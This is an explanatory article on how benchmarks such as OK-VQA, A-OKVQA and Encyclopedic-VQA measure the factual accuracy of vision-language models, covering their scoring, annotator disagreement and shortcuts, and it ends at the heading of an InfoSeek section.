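# Measuring the factual accuracy of vision-language models: what OK-VQA, A-OKVQA, MMBench, MMStar, MFC-Bench and later benchmarks test

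## What counts as a factual answer about an image

A large vision-language model (LVLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. A user can give it a photograph of a mushroom and ask for the species, or a photograph of a cathedral and ask for the architect. Researchers call this task visual question answering (VQA). Many papers call these models multimodal large language models. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) reserves that name for the wider family that also handles video and audio, and uses LVLM for models of images and text.

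Large vision-language models (LVLMs) sometimes state false things in fluent prose. To measure how often, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Developers point to high scores as evidence that a model can be trusted, but how much a score shows about a model's factual knowledge depends on what the questions test. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *VisualSimpleQA* that several popular benchmarks mainly test broad visual understanding. A model could describe a street scene very well while knowing almost nothing about the buildings in it.

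### How an image reaches the language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding, passes the whole sequence through a stack of layers, and predicts the next token. It then adds that token to the sequence and repeats the process. A photograph contains no tokens, so an LVLM has to convert its pixels into a form the language model can process like words.

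Most current LVLMs have three parts, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models more efficient. An image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and produces a list of numbers for each. A projector, usually a small network, converts each list into one of the same length as a word's embedding. The language model then takes the converted patches and the words of the question as a single sequence. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on writing medical reports from scans, calls the converted patches "visual words".

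The pattern goes back to LLaVA, an open model from 2023. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how its developers connected two existing models, the image encoder CLIP and the conversational language model Vicuna, with a small projector. LLaVA-1.5 takes a 336 × 336 pixel image, and its encoder divides the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so one photograph becomes 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens.

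Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, give a compact notation. The encoder *g* turns an image *X*ᵥ into features *g*(*X*ᵥ), and the projector *W* turns those into visual tokens *H*ᵥ = *W* · *g*(*X*ᵥ). The language model receives *H*ᵥ followed by the question's tokens *H*ₜ. It writes its answer *Y* one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is a product over its tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on:

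*p*(*Y* | *H*ᵥ, *H*ₜ) = ∏ⱼ *p*(*y*ⱼ | *H*ᵥ, *H*ₜ, *y*₁, …, *y*ⱼ₋₁)

Each new token can depend on the picture, the question and the answer so far, but the formula doesn't require the picture to have much influence. If the question and the opening words of the answer already make "Paris" likely, the model can write "Paris" while barely using the visual tokens. This causes much of the difficulty in testing LVLMs.

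LLaVA's developers first trained the projector on captioned images while holding the encoder and the language model fixed, and only later adjusted some of the language model's weights. What such a system can state about the history of the Louvre therefore comes largely from text the language model had already been trained on. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes an extreme version in which only the projector is trained.

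Developers train some other models, which *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) calls native multimodal models, on images and text together within one framework, sometimes without a separate encoder. Removing the encoder seems to weaken visual understanding. In the controlled comparisons of *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), a model without an encoder did worse than one with it, even after the researchers enlarged the rest of the network by the encoder's size. A benchmark scores only the text a model produces, so the same questions can test all of these designs.

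### Factual and faithful answers

An answer about an image is factual if it agrees with facts about the world, including facts the image does not show, and faithful if it agrees with what the image shows. *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark for models that take video as input, separates the two by whether checking an answer requires the footage itself or knowledge of the world.

An answer about an image can be wrong about what the image shows or about facts outside it. For example, a model might be given a 1970 photograph of the main courtyard of the Louvre in Paris, which shows an open space with long stone wings around it. If the model answers, "A stone palace around a courtyard. It began as a railway station," it describes the photograph faithfully but gets the history wrong. (The former railway station is the Musée d'Orsay, across the river.) A checker with only the photograph would miss this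 error. If the model instead answers, "The Louvre, with a glass pyramid in the middle of the courtyard," the answer is true of the Louvre today but unfaithful to the photograph, because the pyramid was built in the 1980s. A checker would need to see the photograph to catch this, even with an encyclopedia at hand.

Factuality and faithfulness are harder to separate when a model misidentifies what an image shows. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, define the two terms much as above. They class mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids as a factuality error, since the appearance of a famous landmark is general knowledge, and describing apples as peaches as a faithfulness error. Yet both are misidentifications, and they differ in how much a viewer has to know to name the object, which is a matter of degree.

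*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks from Google, uses "factuality" for both agreement with a supplied document or image and agreement with world knowledge. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same overlap of terms in work on text-only models. Two papers can therefore report factuality scores that measure different things, and anyone comparing them has to check which errors lower each score. For questions about specific things, it helps to treat naming the thing as a separate step.

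### Recognition and recall

To properly answer the question "In what year was the person in this picture born?", a model must work out from the image who the person is (recognition) and then produce the year (recall). The same split applies to any entity, meaning a specific nameable thing such as a person, building, species, product or artwork. *ChineseSimpleVQA* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a photograph of a chestnut and the question of which botanical family it belongs to.

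Suppose a model is shown a picture of the actor Robin Williams, who was born in 1951, and asked for his birth year. If it answers 1950, it may have mistaken Williams for Bill Murray and correctly recalled Murray's birth year, or it may have recognised Williams and got the year wrong. Both errors produce the same answer. A model that mistook Williams for Michael Keaton, who was also born in 1951, would get full marks, so even a correct answer doesn't show that the model recognised Williams.

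Averaging over many questions does not separate failures of recognition from failures of knowledge. If a model recognises a share *r* of the people in a benchmark and recalls the birth year for a share *k* of those it recognises, it scores *r* × *k*, ignoring lucky guesses. A model with *r* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.6 gets 54%, and so does a model with *r* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.9. Their developers could not tell from the score that the first model needs better knowledge and the second needs better recognition.

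A model can have both abilities and still fail to combine them. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, tested seven models on questions about subjects including landmarks, foods and everyday objects. For each model, they kept only the questions where it could name the thing in the picture and could also answer correctly when the question named it. They excluded questions the model could answer from an uninformative image, such as random pixels. On the remaining questions, average accuracy was about 85% when the question named the entity and 42% when only the picture identified it. So *k* depends both on which facts the model has stored and on whether the entity reaches the language model as a name or as visual tokens.

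These were mostly small, older models, so the gap can't be assumed to be the same size in newer ones. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from images with answers from text for 14 models, again counting only entities that the model had recognised. Eleven were less accurate with images. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 30% with text to 19% with images, GPT-4o fell only from 77% to 73%, and two models in Google's Gemma 3 family did not fall at all. The paper's explanation for the large drops is that the language model retrieves facts about a named entity in its early layers, but identifies a pictured entity only in later layers, too late for the early layers to retrieve the fact.

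### Four ways to ask

A benchmark can put the birth-year question in several forms, and the form affects what a correct response is worth.

In **multiple choice**, the model picks from a list, such as 1946, 1949, 1951 and 1955. MMBench and MMStar use this format, which is easy to score. But random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time on average, and a rough estimate of the person's age can rule out some of them.

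In the **direct-answer** format, the model has to write "1951" itself. *SimpleVQA* (2025) consists of 2,025 such questions in English and Chinese. Each question must have only one correct answer. Wang and colleagues, for example, had their annotators ask for the day, month and year of a software release because a plain "when" would allow several correct replies. Someone must also decide whether "the early fifties" counts, and many benchmarks use a judge model for this, a language model that grades answers against a reference.

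A **long answer** responds to a question such as "Who is this, and what is he known for?" It may contain a dozen claims, some right and some wrong, so the grader needs a list of facts to look for. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a model covered one of two essential facts by correctly identifying a Mexican locomotive, but contradicted the other by dating it to 1945 instead of 1949, the date in the reference.

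For a **verdict**, the model receives an image and a claim, such as "This man was born in 1950", and says whether the claim is true. MFC-Bench applies this format to fact-checking. With two possible verdicts, random guessing scores about 50%, and a model can correctly reject 1950 without knowing the real year.

### Memory and search

Parametric knowledge is the information a model can output from its trained weights, without search or documents. Testing it requires a closed-book setting, because with a search tool, the result depends as much on finding and reading the right page as on the information stored in the weights.

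A model with web search still needs to recognize what an image shows, because it is hard to look up something it cannot name. In *Beyond Entity Recognition*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked the same questions under several conditions. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, answered 46.5% correctly from memory and 54.8% with web search. Its score fell to 48.7% when the researchers removed reverse image search, which finds pages that contain a similar picture. When they gave the model the relevant evidence, it answered 86.7% correctly.

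### Scores without the image, and leaked questions

A no-image baseline is the score a model gets when testers withhold the picture. It shows how well the model can do using only the wording of the questions, the answer options and general knowledge. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images and video from six well-known benchmarks, three of them medical, and found that four leading models of late 2025 kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. Guessing accounts for part of this. On a four-option test, a model that scores 75% with pictures would keep a third of that score by choosing at random. Guessing helps much less when a question requires a direct answer instead of a choice between options, and the models that Ma and colleagues tested averaged only about 5% from the question alone.

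A model is contaminated when its training data includes a benchmark's questions or images, and it may then repeat memorised answers. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated Qwen2-VL-7B by training it on MMStar, which raised its score from 62% to 99%. They then altered the pictures so that a different option became correct. On the altered set, the contaminated model scored 56%, while the original model scored 78%.

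Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely have the original model for comparison, and developers often keep their training data secret. The risk is greatest for material that has been public for years. For example, OK-VQA and A-OKVQA use photographs from COCO, a public image collection that Wang and colleagues consider likely to be in the training data of many large vision-language models.

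## Writing questions that need outside knowledge: OK-VQA and A-OKVQA

To test what a model knows, a benchmark needs questions that cannot be answered from the image alone. Early VQA datasets had few of them. The most widely used, itself named VQA, consists largely of questions such as "How many apples are there?" and "What color is the bowl?" Crowd workers had estimated how old a person would need to be to answer 10,000 of its questions. Using these estimates, *OK-VQA* (Marino, Rastegari and colleagues, 2019) found that people aged ten or under could answer more than 78% of those questions. No children were tested, and the paper treats the figure as an approximation, but it suggests that VQA requires very little knowledge.

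Marino and colleagues therefore built OK-VQA (Outside Knowledge VQA), in which they intended every question to require knowledge that the picture does not contain. Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022), including Marino, followed it with a larger set, *A-OKVQA* (Augmented OK-VQA). The COCO photographs in both sets mostly show ordinary kitchens, streets, sports fields and animals. This limits the range of questions, because a photograph of an anonymous kitchen gives a question writer few named things to ask about.

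### Starting from a fact

Two older datasets began with a knowledge base, a store of facts in a fixed format. *Explicit Knowledge-based Reasoning for Visual Question Answering* (2015) introduced one of them, KB-VQA, which has 2,402 questions about 700 images. Each question follows one of 23 templates. Only 263 questions need a lookup in the knowledge base, while 883 need common sense and 1,256 need only the picture.

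For *FVQA* (2016), annotators picked a fact, such as (Cat, CapableOf, ClimbingTrees), then wrote a question that depends on it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) includes an example where the picture shows a fire hydrant and the question is what the red object on the ground can be used for. The dataset stores the answer along with the supporting fact that fire hydrants can be used for fighting fires.

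Questions written this way are very likely to need outside knowledge. For 97.6% of FVQA's questions, at least two human judges agreed that common-sense knowledge was required. When a model gets a question wrong, testers can also see exactly which fact it lacked. But the questions can only cover what the knowledge base already holds, and Schwenk and colleagues consider them fairly trivial for anyone who knows the fact.

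### Starting from a photograph

For OK-VQA, Marino and colleagues showed random COCO photographs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and told them to write questions of their own that would fool a "smart robot". They told the workers to ask questions that needed outside knowledge, and not to ask what was in the image or how many of something there were. Five other workers then answered each question.

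The paper's opening example is a photograph of a teddy bear with the question "Which American president is associated with the stuffed animal seen here?" To answer "Teddy Roosevelt", a model has to recognise a teddy bear, which is easy, and recall that toymakers named it after Roosevelt following an incident on a hunting trip. But the question mentions a stuffed animal, and few presidents are famous for one, so a model that has learned the story could probably answer without the photograph.

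The workers wrote 86,700 questions, many of them poor. Some required only simple counting, some could be answered without looking at the image, and some made no sense. The researchers filtered them by hand, keeping 34,921.

The researchers then removed questions whose answers were too easy to guess. Workers who saw snow, for instance, often asked "What season is it?", so a model could learn to reply "winter" without looking at the image. In each of the training and test sets, the researchers kept at most about five questions with the same most common answer. They also dropped questions on which no two annotators agreed. This left 14,055 questions, about one in six of those the workers had written, with 9,009 for training and 5,046 for testing.

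Five workers then sorted each question into one of ten categories of knowledge: science and technology; geography, history, language and culture; transport; commercial brands; everyday objects and clothes; sport; food; daily life; animals and plants; and the weather. If the workers did not clearly favor one category, the question went into "Other". The categories differ greatly in size. *Reasoning over Vision and Language* (2021), which reports results by category, counts 84 questions on science and technology and 141 on geography, history, language and culture. Together these make up about 4.5% of the test set, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose fewer than five points. Some of the 141 are only loosely connected to the topic ("What fruit come from these trees?").

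### Agreement with the annotators

OK-VQA uses the direct-answer format. To score the answers, Marino and colleagues used VQA accuracy, the standard measure from the older dataset, which compares an answer *a* with those of ten annotators:

accuracy(*a*) = min(*n*ₐ / 3, 1)

Here *n*ₐ is the number of annotators who gave the answer *a*. An answer gets full marks if three or more annotators gave it, two-thirds if two did and a third if one did.

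Since OK-VQA has five annotators per question, each of their answers counts twice. An answer that one person gave has *n*ₐ = 2 and scores 2/3. An answer that two people gave has *n*ₐ = 4, and the cap brings 4/3 down to 1. (The VQA project's own scoring code applies the formula to every group of nine of the ten answers and takes the average, which turns the 2/3 into 0.6 and leaves the full mark as it is.)

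Suppose the question is which fruit family the oranges in a picture belong to, and the five annotators write "citrus", "citrus", "citrus", "orange" and "fruit". A model scores 1 for answering "citrus" and 2/3 for "orange", although orange is not a family. It scores 0 for "Rutaceae", the correct botanical name.

VQA accuracy thus measures agreement with a handful of crowd workers, and it coincides with factual accuracy only when the workers are right and choose the same words as the model. Marino and colleagues reduced the wording problem by stemming the answers, which cuts words back to a common root so that "surf" and "surfing" match. Stemming doesn't help with synonyms, with answers more exact than the annotators' own, or with disagreement among annotators about what a question means. Asked how many chromosomes humans have, some workers wrote 46 and others wrote 23, the number of pairs,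 and the dataset accepts both.

*Towards a Unified Model for Generating Answers and Explanations* (2023) measured how well the annotators agree by removing one reference answer to each question from the list and scoring it against the rest. On OK-VQA, an answer picked at random scored 55.0% on average, and the most common answer scored 80.9%. On the direct-answer version of A-OKVQA, the figures were 57.3% and 66.2%. A model can exceed these figures, since its answer is compared with the full list and so has a slightly better chance of a match. Given this disagreement among annotators, a score of 60% on either benchmark does not imply that the model was factually wrong on the other 40% of the questions.

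### The results of 2019

The best systems of the time did badly on OK-VQA. MUTAN, a leading VQA model, scored 26.4%, while the best result on the older VQA dataset was about 72%. A simple network that received only the question scored 14.9%. Marino and colleagues took MUTAN's lead over this network as evidence that answering the questions requires the image.

The OK-VQA paper introduced ArticleNet to test whether an encyclopedia would help. ArticleNet combines words from the question with the names of objects that image classifiers detect, searches Wikipedia for each combination, extracts the most relevant sentences and picks the most likely answer word. It scored only 5.3% by itself, but feeding its best sentences into MUTAN gave 27.8%, the highest result in the paper.

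These scores are now out of date, but the pattern in them is still informative. Replacing a small image network with one from the same family that was more than eight times as deep raised MUTAN's score only from 23.6% to 26.4%. Retrieval added only 1.4 points. In science and technology, where one might expect the hardest facts, the network given only the question scored 19.8% against MUTAN's 20.5%, a difference of less than one question out of the category's 84.

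### How much of OK-VQA is factual

On its *OK-VQA* page, the Allen Institute for AI describes the dataset as "Manually filtered to ensure all questions require outside knowledge" and gives Wikipedia as an example of a source. But in the paper, Marino and colleagues write that most of the questions need knowledge that Wikipedia does not supply, such as common sense and visual knowledge.

The two statements are compatible if "outside knowledge" means anything that is not in the pixels. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj illustrate the purpose of OK-VQA with the question "Why are people wearing helmets?" The answer isn't visible in the photograph, so it counts as outside knowledge, but nobody would look it up. A correct answer shows that a model understands cycling, but not whether it would get a date or a name right.

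Jain, Kothyari and colleagues (2021), in *Select, Substitute, Search*, sorted the questions by what a system has to do to answer them. They found that 18% require it to detect an object in the image and then reason over an outside source about that object, as in "How many chromosomes do these creatures have?" Another 7% only require reading text in the image, and 12% ask for opinion or speculation ("Can you guess the celebration where the people are enjoying?"). The remaining questions, more than 60%, showed no clear pattern of reasoning.

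The audit also found questions that the filters had missed. "Pigeons are also known as what?" can be answered without the image. Jain and colleagues considered the image sufficient to answer "Which breed of dog is it?", although by the definitions used here, naming a breed is recognition and takes knowledge. The OK-VQA sample questions in *Rethinking LLM-Guided Visual Question Answering* (Saha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) include further cases, such as "What pattern is on the zebras?" and a question about the shape of a bed.

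Guessing also remained easier than intended, despite the cap on frequent answers. Jain and colleagues found that 48.9% of the answers in the test set also occur in the training set. Most systems of the time chose from a fixed list of common training answers instead of composing their own. That approach worked well on this dataset because the 2,000 most frequent answers cover 88.5% of the test set, according to Marino and colleagues' own statistics. Such a system can score well even though it cannot express a rare fact.

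Jain and colleagues were promoting their own dataset, so they had some reason to be severe. But their 18% is consistent with what Marino and colleagues had already conceded about Wikipedia, and with the small size of the science and history categories. Schwenk and colleagues later described OK-VQA as biased towards "simple lookup knowledge", such as the capital of a country, but judging by the audit, lookup questions are a minority.

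*Reasoning over Vision and Language* reports that its model struggled most with questions about exact facts and entities, such as place names, famous people and historical dates. These questions are rare in OK-VQA, so they barely affect a model's overall score. *VLC-BERT* (2022) offers a rough way to separate them. To focus on common sense, it excluded every question with a named entity in the question or answer, as well as questions involving numbers, dates, directions or symbols. A reader interested in factual accuracy could apply the same rules and keep the questions that involve named entities, numbers or dates.

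### Replacing "elephant" with "this animal"

Jain and colleagues' dataset, S3VQA, contains only lookup questions. Its name refers to the three steps a system takes to answer them. Given a photograph of an elephant and the question "What is this animal poached for?", the system selects the phrase "this animal", substitutes "elephant", and searches for the answer to "What is an elephant poached for?"

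The researchers produced the questions by following these steps in reverse. They took an object class, such as "peacock", from Open Images, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and found the matching Wikipedia page. A language model wrote questions and answers from the page's text. The researchers kept the questions that mentioned the peacock, replaced the word with a broader term ("this bird"), and attached a photograph of a peacock. People then removed any question that could be answered from the image alone. This left about 7,500 questions, each with exactly one accepted answer.

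This recipe guarantees that a question needs both the picture and an outside fact, which OK-VQA's open instructions could not. It also lets testers measure recognition separately. On the lookup questions from OK-VQA, the researchers' own system scored 33.6% when a person had replaced phrases like "this animal" with the right word. With the original wording, the system had to identify the object itself and scored 18.1%, a little over half as much.

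BLOCK, an established VQA model, scored close to zero on S3VQA, against 24.1% on the lookup questions from OK-VQA. The scoring explains a good part of the drop. BLOCK could only give answers that appear in the training set, and only 11.6% of S3VQA's test answers do, so it could not have scored much above that. S3VQA also accepts only one answer per question, while OK-VQA's lookup questions accept several.

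The questions in S3VQA are about kinds of things, such as peacocks and elephants. Later datasets such as InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA added questions about individual buildings, people or species.

### How A-OKVQA screened its questions

Schwenk and colleagues wanted questions that require more reasoning than looking up a fact. In one of their examples, an elderly man sits on a motorised cart, and the question is what he has trouble doing. The model has to work out that people use such carts to avoid walking.

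A-OKVQA uses COCO photographs with more than three objects, since it is hard to write interesting questions about sparse pictures. The 437 crowd workers who wrote the questions first had to pass a qualification task. Each question had to require looking at the image and some common sense or specialised knowledge, take more thought than naming an object, and differ from earlier questions. To discourage repetition, the researchers gave each worker batches of similar photographs, such as several baseball games in a row, and showed the five most similar existing questions before the worker could submit a new one.

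The researchers then screened the questions in two rounds. They first deleted every question that Pythia, an older VQA model, answered correctly. Three other workers then judged each remaining question, and the researchers kept it only if the majority thought it met the criteria. The screening removed 37,687 questions, about 60% of the total, and left 24,903. According to Schwenk and colleagues, most of the rejected questions asked for an object, a count or a colour, or could be answered without the image.

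Filtering with a model shapes the dataset around that model's weaknesses, as the paper acknowledges. The filter removed questions that Pythia happened to guess correctly, even if they were good tests of knowledge. It was also more likely to keep questions with a wrong answer in the key, because a correct answer from Pythia would be marked wrong.

Each question comes in two formats, multiple choice and direct answer. According to Schwenk and colleagues, the worker who wrote the question supplied the correct answer and three wrong options, and nine other people then wrote free-form answers, making ten in all for the direct-answer version. Finally, workers wrote three rationales per question, each explaining in a sentence or two why the answer is correct. In the sample entry on the Allen Institute for AI's *A-OKVQA* code page, the question is "What is the man by the bags awaiting?" and the options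 are skateboarder, train, delivery and cab. The rationale is that a train would not be on the street, nobody brings luggage to wait for a delivery, and the skateboarder is already there, so the answer is cab.

GPV-2, the best model in the paper, answered 40.7% of the direct-answer test questions correctly, and 51.7% when the researchers also gave it a human-written rationale. Many rationales contain the answer, and when the researchers blanked it out, the score fell to 43.9%. So only about three of the 11 points that the rationales added came from the explanation itself.

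### A multiple-choice test that does not need the question

The multiple-choice results expose a weakness that the direct-answer results do not. This table gives test-set accuracy from Schwenk and colleagues' experiments.

| Model | What it received besides any options | Multiple choice | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | nothing | 25.4% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3 (a mid-sized version) | question | 35.2% | 11.5% |
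| CLIP, no extra training | image | 53.9% | 2.3% |
| CLIP, no extra training | image and question | 45.7% | 0.7% |
| ClipCap | image and question | 51.4% | 25.9% |
| GPV-2 | image and question | 53.7% | 40.7% |
| GPV-2 | image, question and human rationale | 67.2% | 51.7% |

CLIP's developers trained the image encoder that LLaVA uses together with a text encoder, so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. For the 53.9% in the table, the researchers encoded the photograph and each of the four options, then chose the option whose numbers were closest to the photograph's. Without the question, CLIP still scored more than twice the chance level and slightly better than GPV-2, the best specialised model, which had both the question and the image. Adding the question to CLIP's input lowered its score, because the method blends the question's numbers with the picture's,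 which makes the match less clear.

A likely reason is that someone who has to invent three wrong answers for a photograph of a kitchen will often name things that are not in the kitchen. A system can discard those answers just by checking which word suits the picture. Matching words to the picture does not always work, however. In the question about the man with the bags, the skateboarder is in the picture and the cab apparently is not, so matching would probably lead to the wrong option.

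The comparison is a little unfair to some of the specialised models. The researchers had trained them to write answers, and for multiple choice took the option closest in meaning to what the model wrote. GPV-2 ranked the four options directly, so it did not have this disadvantage, but it still did no better than CLIP did without being given the question.

A no-image baseline would not have revealed the problem, because the best system that saw only the question and the options scored 38.6%, which is above chance but not alarming. Anyone writing multiple-choice questions about images therefore also needs to run the opposite test, with the image and the options but no question. The shortcut disappears in the direct-answer format, where CLIP without the question drops to 2.3%.

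### Which kinds of knowledge A-OKVQA needs

Schwenk and colleagues had annotators label 1,000 test questions with the type of knowledge they require. There were four types:

- Commonsense knowledge is about human social behaviour, for example that someone making many doughnuts in a cart is selling them.
- Visual knowledge is about how things look, for example that muted colours suggest the 1950s.
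- Knowledge-base questions need a fact that one could look up.
- Physical knowledge comes from everyday experience, for example that shade is cooler than sunlight.

The paper presents the shares as a chart and says that most questions fall under commonsense and visual knowledge. The exact counts can be worked out from its table of six models' accuracy on each type. With ten reference answers, a question scores 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a model's average on a type must be a whole number of thirds divided by the number of questions of that type. For physical knowledge, all six averages fit 28 questions. The same method gives 437 visual, 358 commonsense and 177 knowledge-base questions, and the four counts add up to 1,000.

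Roughly 80% of A-OKVQA concerns how things look and how people behave, and about 18% concerns facts that an encyclopedia might hold. A model could get all of these knowledge-base questions wrong and still score up to 82%. The models in the paper were weakest on these questions. GPV-2, for example, answered 25.2% of them correctly, compared with 39.8% of the commonsense questions and 41.2% of the visual ones. Its overall score of 40.7% barely reflects that difference.

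The labels are approximate. Schwenk and colleagues note that the line between commonsense and visual knowledge is often unclear, although this would not change the share of knowledge-base questions much. Their example of a knowledge-base fact, that hot dogs were invented in Austria, is also open to dispute, since Frankfurt claims the sausage too and Americans usually claim to have first put it in a bun.

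A-OKVQA argues that OK-VQA relied too much on lookup and sets out to test reasoning, so none of this is a fault by its own standards. But anyone who switches to it from OK-VQA for a stricter test of factual accuracy will get a test designed for a different purpose.

Models also did worse on questions with rare answers. GPV-2 scored 44.7% on questions whose answer appeared more than 200 times in the training data, but 10.2% on those whose answer appeared one to five times. ViLBERT, an older model that picks from a fixed list of answers, scored 35.9% and 0%. Questions about unusual things tend to have unusual answers, so a dataset in which 82.7% of the test questions have an answer that also occurs in the training set will make a model look better informed than it is.

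### Wrong answers in the key

Before writing a rationale for A-OKVQA, workers had to confirm the correct answer, and the researchers discarded questions on which the workers disagreed. Some errors remained, and *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning* (2024) shows two. One photograph contains a sign that reads "dentist", but the answer key gives an answer related to the heart instead of teeth. Another shows beer in a fridge, but the key gives water. Its researchers found these errors by comparing the key with GPT-4o's answers, and they dropped every question on which the two differed. This is a reasonable way to clean training data, but it would be circular for a test, because the remaining questions would be the ones GPT-4o gets right.

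*Towards a Unified Model for Generating Answers and Explanations* examined a random sample of its own model's errors on the two benchmarks. In some cases the model lacked knowledge or misread the image. In others it gave a plausible answer that the metric rejected because of a plural or a space. Many errors came from problems in the datasets: wrong reference answers, subjective or unanswerable questions, unclear wording, and questions that needed neither the image nor any knowledge. In a separate test on A-OKVQA, removing the image lowered the model's accuracy from 50.4% to 39.2%, which is still more than three-quarters of its original score.

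Neither study gives an error rate for a random sample of all questions, which a reader would need to correct a published score. The second study sampled only questions the model had failed, and bad questions are bound to be overrepresented among those.

### Recent scores

Scores on the Allen Institute for AI's *OK-VQA Leaderboard* range from 14.93% for the question-only network of 2019 to 61.11% for a system named Prophet. Much of the progress came from language models. PICa, which reached 48.0%, gave GPT-3 a written caption in place of the photograph, along with 16 solved examples, and at the time this beat every system trained specifically for the task, as Saha and colleagues recount. A one-sentence caption contained enough visual information to set a record, so the questions cannot depend much on fine detail.

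At the top of the table, Prophet leads PromptCap by 0.7 points, which is about the sampling error of a single score on 5,046 questions. Both score above the 55% that a randomly chosen annotator's answer earned, so further gains may come as much from predicting the annotators' wording as from more knowledge.

Researchers still use both sets to compare small systems. In October 2026, Saha and colleagues reported 39.4% on OK-VQA for a compact model that received hints from a language model, compared with 29.4% without the hints. They kept only questions with one of the 500 most frequent answers and required an exact match, so neither score is comparable with those on the leaderboard. *Cross Domain Evaluation of Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of different datasets* (2025) reported 25.2% for a system that writes out its reasoning before it answers, which is lower than the best result of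 2019. The paper attributes the low score to the lack of retrieval and to ambiguous questions.

A-OKVQA remains available in evaluation toolkits such as EvalScope, whose *A-OKVQA* module supports both formats. Submissions to the official test set are limited, so researchers often report validation results instead, as *Multi-Agents Based on Large Language Models for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering* (2024) does. The validation set has about 1,100 questions, so a score near 60% has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, and small differences between systems are weak evidence that one is better.

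Both benchmarks can therefore still rank small models and show whether a new training method helps, but there is no good evidence that they distinguish between the strongest models. The OK-VQA leaderboard lists none of the leading general-purpose models of 2025 or 2026, and a new entry from one of them would be hard to interpret. The model may have seen OK-VQA's questions and answers in training, since the Allen Institute for AI offers them for download. Also, most systems on the leaderboard were trained on OK-VQA's training questions, which teach a model to reply in one or two plain words, as the annotators did. A stronger model without that training could answer "Rutaceae" and score lower than a weaker one that has learned to write "citrus".

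## Asking about specific named things, from memory or with search

OK-VQA and A-OKVQA started from everyday photographs. To ask about specific things, two large datasets from 2023, Encyclopedic-VQA and InfoSeek, start instead from entities that have encyclopedia articles. They pair each entity with photographs of it and ask about something in the article that no photograph could show, such as who founded a monastery.

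### Encyclopedic-VQA: from article to question

*Encyclopedic VQA* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2023) takes its entities from two existing image collections, one with 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species and the other with 4 million photographs of 200,000 landmarks. Both collections came with labels for what each picture shows, so nobody had to identify the species or landmarks by eye. The researchers kept only those that matched exactly one English Wikipedia article, which left 80% of the species and half of the landmarks.

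Some questions came from handwritten templates, about ten for each broad type of thing, such as monasteries or reptiles ("Who founded this monastery?"). Annotators then read the Wikipedia page for a particular monastery or reptile, looked for the answer to each question and marked the section that contained it. They never saw a photograph. They dropped any question that the page did not answer, which left about four per species and three per landmark.

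A language model produced most of the other questions by turning statements in an article into questions and answers. The researchers kept only the questions that named the entity, about one in twenty, and people checked that the article supported the answer. Another model then replaced the name with a general term, so that "Where is the Église Saint-Cannat located?" became "Where is this church located?" S3VQA made the same kind of substitution, but here the picture has to show one particular church.

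The dataset also includes questions whose answer is a list, such as the fish in a lake, and two-hop questions, which need two articles in succession, such as one asking for the lifespan of the pictured animal's main predator. It has 221,000 question-answer pairs, each with up to five photographs, about 16,700 species and landmarks. The dataset comes with a copy of two million Wikipedia articles from August 2022, and each answer is linked to the section that supports it.

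### Sight, memory and reading in Encyclopedic-VQA

As Mensink and colleagues argue, a model needs the picture to answer a templated question such as "Who founded this monastery?", because every monastery has a different founder. But templates supplied only about 15,000 of the question-answer pairs. Around 175,000 pairs have question wording that appears nowhere else in the dataset, and an unusual question can reveal its subject even without the picture.

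PaLM, a language model that received only the text of the questions, answered 19.7% of the test's single-hop questions correctly. PaLI, an LVLM that also received the photographs, answered 13.0% correctly, although it held the record on OK-VQA at the time with 64.5%. A model can therefore score about 20% on these questions without the photographs. The comparison does not show that the photographs are useless, because PaLM had more factual knowledge than PaLI.

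The researchers then gave both models more and more help. This table, from Mensink and colleagues, shows accuracy on the single-hop questions.

| Extra text the model received | PaLI (with photograph) | PaLM (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 13.0% | 19.7% |
| name of the entity | 16.7% | 31.0% |
| the entity's Wikipedia article | 29.7% | 78.4% |
| the section with the answer | 48.8% | 87.0% |
| a section found through Google Lens | 28.1% | 48.8% |

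PaLM missed more than two-thirds of the questions even when it was given the name and didn't need to recognize anything. Giving it the article raised its score by another 47 points. Recall was therefore a bigger obstacle than recognition for these models.

In the last row, Google Lens, an image search service, identified the entity and PaLM picked out the relevant section of its article. The system found the right section for 45.6% of the questions and answered 82.3% of those correctly. With the wrong section, it still answered 20.7% correctly. So about 11 points of its 48.8% overall accuracy came from questions where it read the wrong section and was presumably guessing or relying on memory. Overall accuracy doesn't separate these answers from the others, so identifying them requires the pointers to the evidence.

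### InfoSeek: questions from curiosity and from a database

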